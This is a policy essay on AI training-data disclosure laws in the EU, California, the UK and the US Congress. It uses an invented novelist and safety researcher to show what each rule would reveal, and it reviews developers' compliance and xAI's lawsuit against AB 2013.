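Congress has not overridden AB 2013, California's training-data law, so it is still in force, as is the EU's training summary requirement. The other disclosure rules that creative groups wanted have failed or stalled. An invented example shows how much the answer to one simple question would vary under the different rules.

A novelist wants to know whether a large American developer trained its new chatbot model on her book. In this example, it did. Without her knowledge, the developer downloaded a collection of 200,000 pirated novels that includes hers, and its crawler copied three sample chapters from her website. It trained the model in the US and released it worldwide in 2026.

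### What the novelist would learn

In the EU, the novelist would start with the developer's public summary. The pirated collection counts as a public dataset, so the developer must name it only if it makes up more than 3% of the public text used in training. If each novel is about 120,000 tokens, the collection holds 24 billion. If the developer also used 3 trillion tokens of other public text, the novels make up less than 1% of the public text, and the developer can describe them only in general terms, such as "fiction in English".

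She could also write to the developer. The European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about websites missing from their summaries, but only about works that rightsholders put on a particular site themselves. The recommendation would cover her sample chapters but not the pirated novel, and the developer is free to ignore it. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page has a form for complaints about how the company follows the code of practice's copyright chapter, which may be the closest thing she has to a way of making enquiries.

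The summary need not cover works that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question, unless the model learns from them. This gap matters less than it seems because outsiders can often see retrieval for themselves. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar presumed that Google's chatbot had used the publisher's articles in its answers, though nothing suggested that Google had trained on them.

She would learn less under California's AB 2013. The developer's statement would confirm that its datasets contain copyrighted material and describe their sources in general terms, which she could have guessed.

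Under amendment 49D, which the Commons rejected, British regulations would have required an AI developer to tell a novelist that it had used her novel and how it had obtained it. How the developer obtained the novel may matter more in an American court than the fact that it used it, as the authors' settlement with Anthropic showed.

The TRAIN Act would give a novelist access to the records that identify her book, but only if she could first state a good-faith belief that the developer had used it. She would have grounds for that belief if the developer's chatbot recited a page of the novel, but she might have only a suspicion if the developer had trained it not to quote books. Under the CLEAR Act, she could search a public database for her title without any prior suspicion, though she would find it only if developers' notices listed individual books.

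### How the domain list treats a small website

The developer must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. In an invented example, a crawler collects 5 trillion tokens of text from 1 million domains. The largest 100,000 domains supply 4.5 trillion tokens, so the published list accounts for 90% of the text. The smallest domain on the list supplies 3 million tokens.

The novelist's website supplied 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, and would have needed 150 times as much text to make the list. Posting the whole novel would not have been enough, because a site would need 25 novels of that length to reach the threshold. The 900,000 domains left off the list, including hers, supplied just over half a million tokens each on average.

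The list in this example represents the text fairly well but omits nine-tenths of the sites. It helps an official who wants to know what kind of material went into a model, but does little for anyone asking about a particular small site.

Writers who publish on a large blogging platform could not tell from the list whether the crawler had copied their pages, because the template asks only for domains in the form "example.com" and so would show only the platform. Developers also had difficulties with the rule, and MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that its scope was unclear.

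### What a safety researcher would learn

A safety researcher wants to know whether the same model's training data included papers on making a virus more transmissible, or working code for attacking industrial control systems. In this example, the developer scraped both, removed the virus papers before training and kept the code.

The EU summary might show that the developer had scraped a large archive of scientific papers and a code-sharing site, but not which papers or which code. The template requires developers to describe the removal of illegal content but excludes "data selection practices", so the developer could choose not to mention its filter, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had learned from the papers.

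AB 2013 comes closer to answering her question, because developers must state whether they cleaned or processed their data and why. But a sentence about filtering for quality and safety would probably meet that requirement. Amendment 49D and the TRAIN Act would help her only if she owned the copyright in one of the papers, and scientists often assign that to a journal.

Safety-transparency laws cover a model's capabilities rather than its training data. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The researcher could learn from the summary whether the developer found in testing that the model gave real help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. She would be relying on the developer's own account and would not see its incident reports, which go to state officials.

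| Rule | Position | What the novelist learns | What the safety researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | In force | That the data included fiction | Large sites scraped, but not what the developer filtered out |
| AB 2013 | In force | That the data included copyrighted works | Perhaps that the developer filtered the data |
| UK amendment 49D | Rejected | That the developer used her book, and how it got it | Nothing |
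| TRAIN Act | Not passed | That the developer used her book, if she already has grounds to suspect it | Nothing |
| CLEAR Act | Not passed | That the developer used her book, if notices list titles | Which copyrighted papers the developer used, if notices list titles |
| SB 53 | In force | Nothing | A summary of the developer's own risk assessments |

If the researcher could have only one kind of information, she should choose the test results, because a model can become dangerous by combining ordinary textbooks, or learn little from an alarming paper. The training data would still help her judge how long a safeguard is likely to last. Someone who downloads a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing requests, but teaching it virology it never learned takes more data and skill.

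She might not want the data published, because a public list of the most dangerous papers in a training set would help the people she worries about. Confidential access for evaluators would suit her better, but none of the rules in the table provides it.

### Compliance in the EU

The table assumes that developers do everything the rules require, but in the EU they have not. The duty to publish a summary took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year without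 enforcement.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, looked for public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

The researchers graded each document against 242 questions, giving more weight to the important ones. They gave one grade for transparency, based on how clear, complete and accurate the information is, and another for usefulness, based on how easily people can find, understand and act on it. A summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. In answer to a question about its use of public data,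 the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These grades are not a strict test of legal compliance, because the researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory. A developer that gave only the legal minimum therefore lost marks.

Developers published many more summaries once the Commission could fine them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same Dublin group, counted 39 in early August. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked more than 30 companies, including those that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions, how they were complying with EU copyright rules (Euractiv,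 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release.

By early December, AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. All six of the large developers that had published nothing in January now had at least one. So did the Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, whereas in August the group had found only one Chinese developer's summary. Some of the increase may come from better searching, because the documents had been very hard to find, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to prompt publication than the legal duty alone.

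The large developers' summaries are still poor. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 and Meta's for Muse Spark each got a C and a D+. The top grades went to small or publicly backed developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

Disclosure is easier for small developers, since many train on public datasets that they have no reason to hide. Others use licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. The image company Bria AI trains only on licensed pictures, and its summary for Bria 3.2 earned an A+ for usefulness. But a photographer whose agency had licensed her pictures to a company like Bria might not learn that from such a summary.

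In August, the summaries lacked the details that rightsholders most wanted. No developer had named the websites it crawled, so the 10% rule had not yet produced any lists. Most developers said that they had used Common Crawl but not which release. Each release covers a different set of pages, so site owners could not check whether theirs were included. Mistral had not named its crawlers, and site owners need those names to block them. None of the summaries mentioned the datasets at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

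In December the tracker listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Luna had one. Google made 14 of the 46, but it may consider some of them covered because it sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models. The group calls its list preliminary.

### California's statements and xAI's lawsuit

Developers complied with AB 2013 faster than with the EU rule but gave even less detail. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published statements early on. AI CERTs, a certification company, also lists Meta, Stability AI, Midjourney and Character.AI, and reports that OpenAI's statement mentions trillions of tokens from public sources, partners and users. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first statements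 were broad and did not describe particular datasets.

The law may require only general statements. It asks for a "high-level" summary but does not define the term, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues from the style and layout of Anthropic's statement that a chatbot wrote it. If so, the statement could still be accurate, but it would suggest that the company did not expect close scrutiny.

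Nobody seems to have counted the companies that published nothing. There could be many, because AB 2013 also appears to cover businesses that substantially modify another company's model, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. It also made a due process claim. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap.

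In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, California's AI training data disclosure law, while xAI's case against it continued. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). The judge accepted that the company had the right to sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found its trade secrets claim too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. To succeed, xAI had to show that the particular facts AB 2013 would make it publish were secret and valuable because they were secret.

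IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reported an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The outcome matters to safety advocates because, if the court held that a state cannot compel a developer to describe its data, other companies could use that reasoning to challenge SB 53, which requires them to publish their safety frameworks.

### What developers disclosed voluntarily

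Developers published little about their data before either law had any force. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The index's first edition, in 2023, found every company opaque about its training data. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. The scores also cover subjects such as computing costs and risks, so they do not show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less about training data.

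The 2025 edition appeared just before AB 2013 took effect and eight months before the EU could enforce its own rule. It shows that companies were voluntarily disclosing less while legislators were making some disclosure compulsory. The 2026 summaries, though vague, are therefore an improvement on what companies had chosen to publish.

### Three objections to fuller disclosure

Developers object that fuller disclosure would reveal trade secrets, that there is no reliable register of who owns what, and that listing every work would cost too much. Each objection is stronger against some rules than others.

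Trade secrets are the best argument against public lists. A rival could learn something from a complete inventory of another company's data, especially if it included proportions, but very little from a letter telling one novelist that her book was in the collection. A legislature that wants to protect trade secrets will therefore tend to prefer private answers, as in amendment 49D and the TRAIN Act. These would help the novelist but not safety researchers.

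The European Parliament has proposed a trusted intermediary that would receive the details in confidence. This could serve both rightsholders and researchers, but researchers would benefit only if the law let safety evaluators consult the intermediary too.

The lack of a register is an obstacle to any rule that requires developers to work out which of their data are under copyright. Mullin, in his article as copied on Techdirt's *ai training* page, points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works. Software companies can register their code without revealing it, and two pictures on the same page may have different legal status. The CLEAR Act would face this problem if it required a list of protected works, which amendment 49B would have required.

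The objection does not apply when the owner asks first, because the novelist knows she owns her book and can send the developer a few distinctive sentences to search for. It also does not apply to the EU summary, which covers all content whether or not anyone owns it. A legislature could extend that approach by requiring developers to publish the addresses and titles of everything they used, and leave owners to look for their own works.

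The work needed to compile such a list depends on what it contains. The addresses of a billion web pages, at 100 characters each, would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Listing the works within those pages would be far harder, because a single blog post may quote a poem, embed a photograph and reproduce a song lyric. Developers may also have lost track of older data. For models released before August 2025, the EU template lets them explain gaps in their summaries if recovering the information would be a disproportionate burden.

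Any fixed cost would burden small companies more than Google, as opponents of AB 412 argued. But small developers wrote the best EU summaries, so cost does not explain why large developers' summaries are vague. Cost might still matter for a duty to search for individual works on request, which nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

Another criticism is that disclosure may change little even when companies provide it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what laws require companies to disclose and what they publish, and an "impact gap" between published information and any real change in developers' behaviour or public understanding. The enforcement gap is clear in the EU record. The impact gap depends on what people can do with the information. Even if the novelist could prove that the developer had trained on her book, an American court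 might still rule that the training was fair use.

### Did copyright widen or narrow disclosure?

One view is that copyright lobbying won disclosure about training data that nobody else could have won. The best evidence is the EU summary requirement. Rightsholders pressed for it while safety advocates focused on tests and risk assessments. It applies to every general-purpose model, whereas the main safety duties cover only the most powerful. SB 53, the safety advocates' main success in California, does not require developers to publish anything about their training data.

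The EU summary also serves people outside the creative industries. The Commission's notice says it can help people enforce their data protection rights, help companies that build on a model check for discrimination, and help scientists study risks.

Disclosure rules have also had support from outside the creative industries. California passed AB 2013 without any known creative sponsor, and its stated aim was to help consumers compare AI systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). Open Future campaigned for the EU template to cover more than copyright. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says that the Commission's notice reflects Open Future's list of interests and that the template's categories of data follow Open Future's proposal, though officials required less detail.

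The Foundation Model Transparency Index's own account credits its 2023 edition with influencing the AI Act's transparency rules. That edition appeared in October 2023, six months after members of the European Parliament drafted the copyright clause, so it may have shaped the final text but could not have been the source of the summary requirement. Most likely, rightsholders helped to get a disclosure duty into the Act and other campaigners then widened its purpose.

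The opposing view is that copyright lobbying narrowed disclosure to what litigants need. The British amendments fit this view, because 49D dropped the public disclosure in 49B and would have required disclosure only to copyright owners. Ministers' objections to the cost prompted the change, so it was not the creative groups' own idea. But Baroness Kidron could give up publication because rightsholders did not need it, whereas a sponsor acting for safety researchers would have lost something those researchers needed. The TRAIN Act and AB 412 were also designed for copyright owners, and neither would have required disclosure to the public.

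The narrowing argument is weaker for the laws in force. It assumes that legislators would otherwise have passed something broader, but there is no sign that any safety group proposed a duty to disclose dangerous training data and lost out to copyright. The laws also fail the litigants. The novelist cannot find out whether a developer used her book, as she could if rightsholders had narrowed the laws to their own needs.

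The argument would become stronger if Congress passed the TRAIN Act. Record labels, authors and unions could then get answers privately and would have less reason to campaign for public disclosure. Safety researchers and privacy campaigners would have to defend it without them. The CLEAR Act would carry less of this risk because its database would be open to everyone.

The EU could solve the safety researcher's problem without a new law. The Commission has said that it will review the template where necessary, and it could then add a question about whether the developer removed legal but dangerous material, such as the virus papers, before training. A short answer would tell the researcher what she wanted to know without naming the papers.
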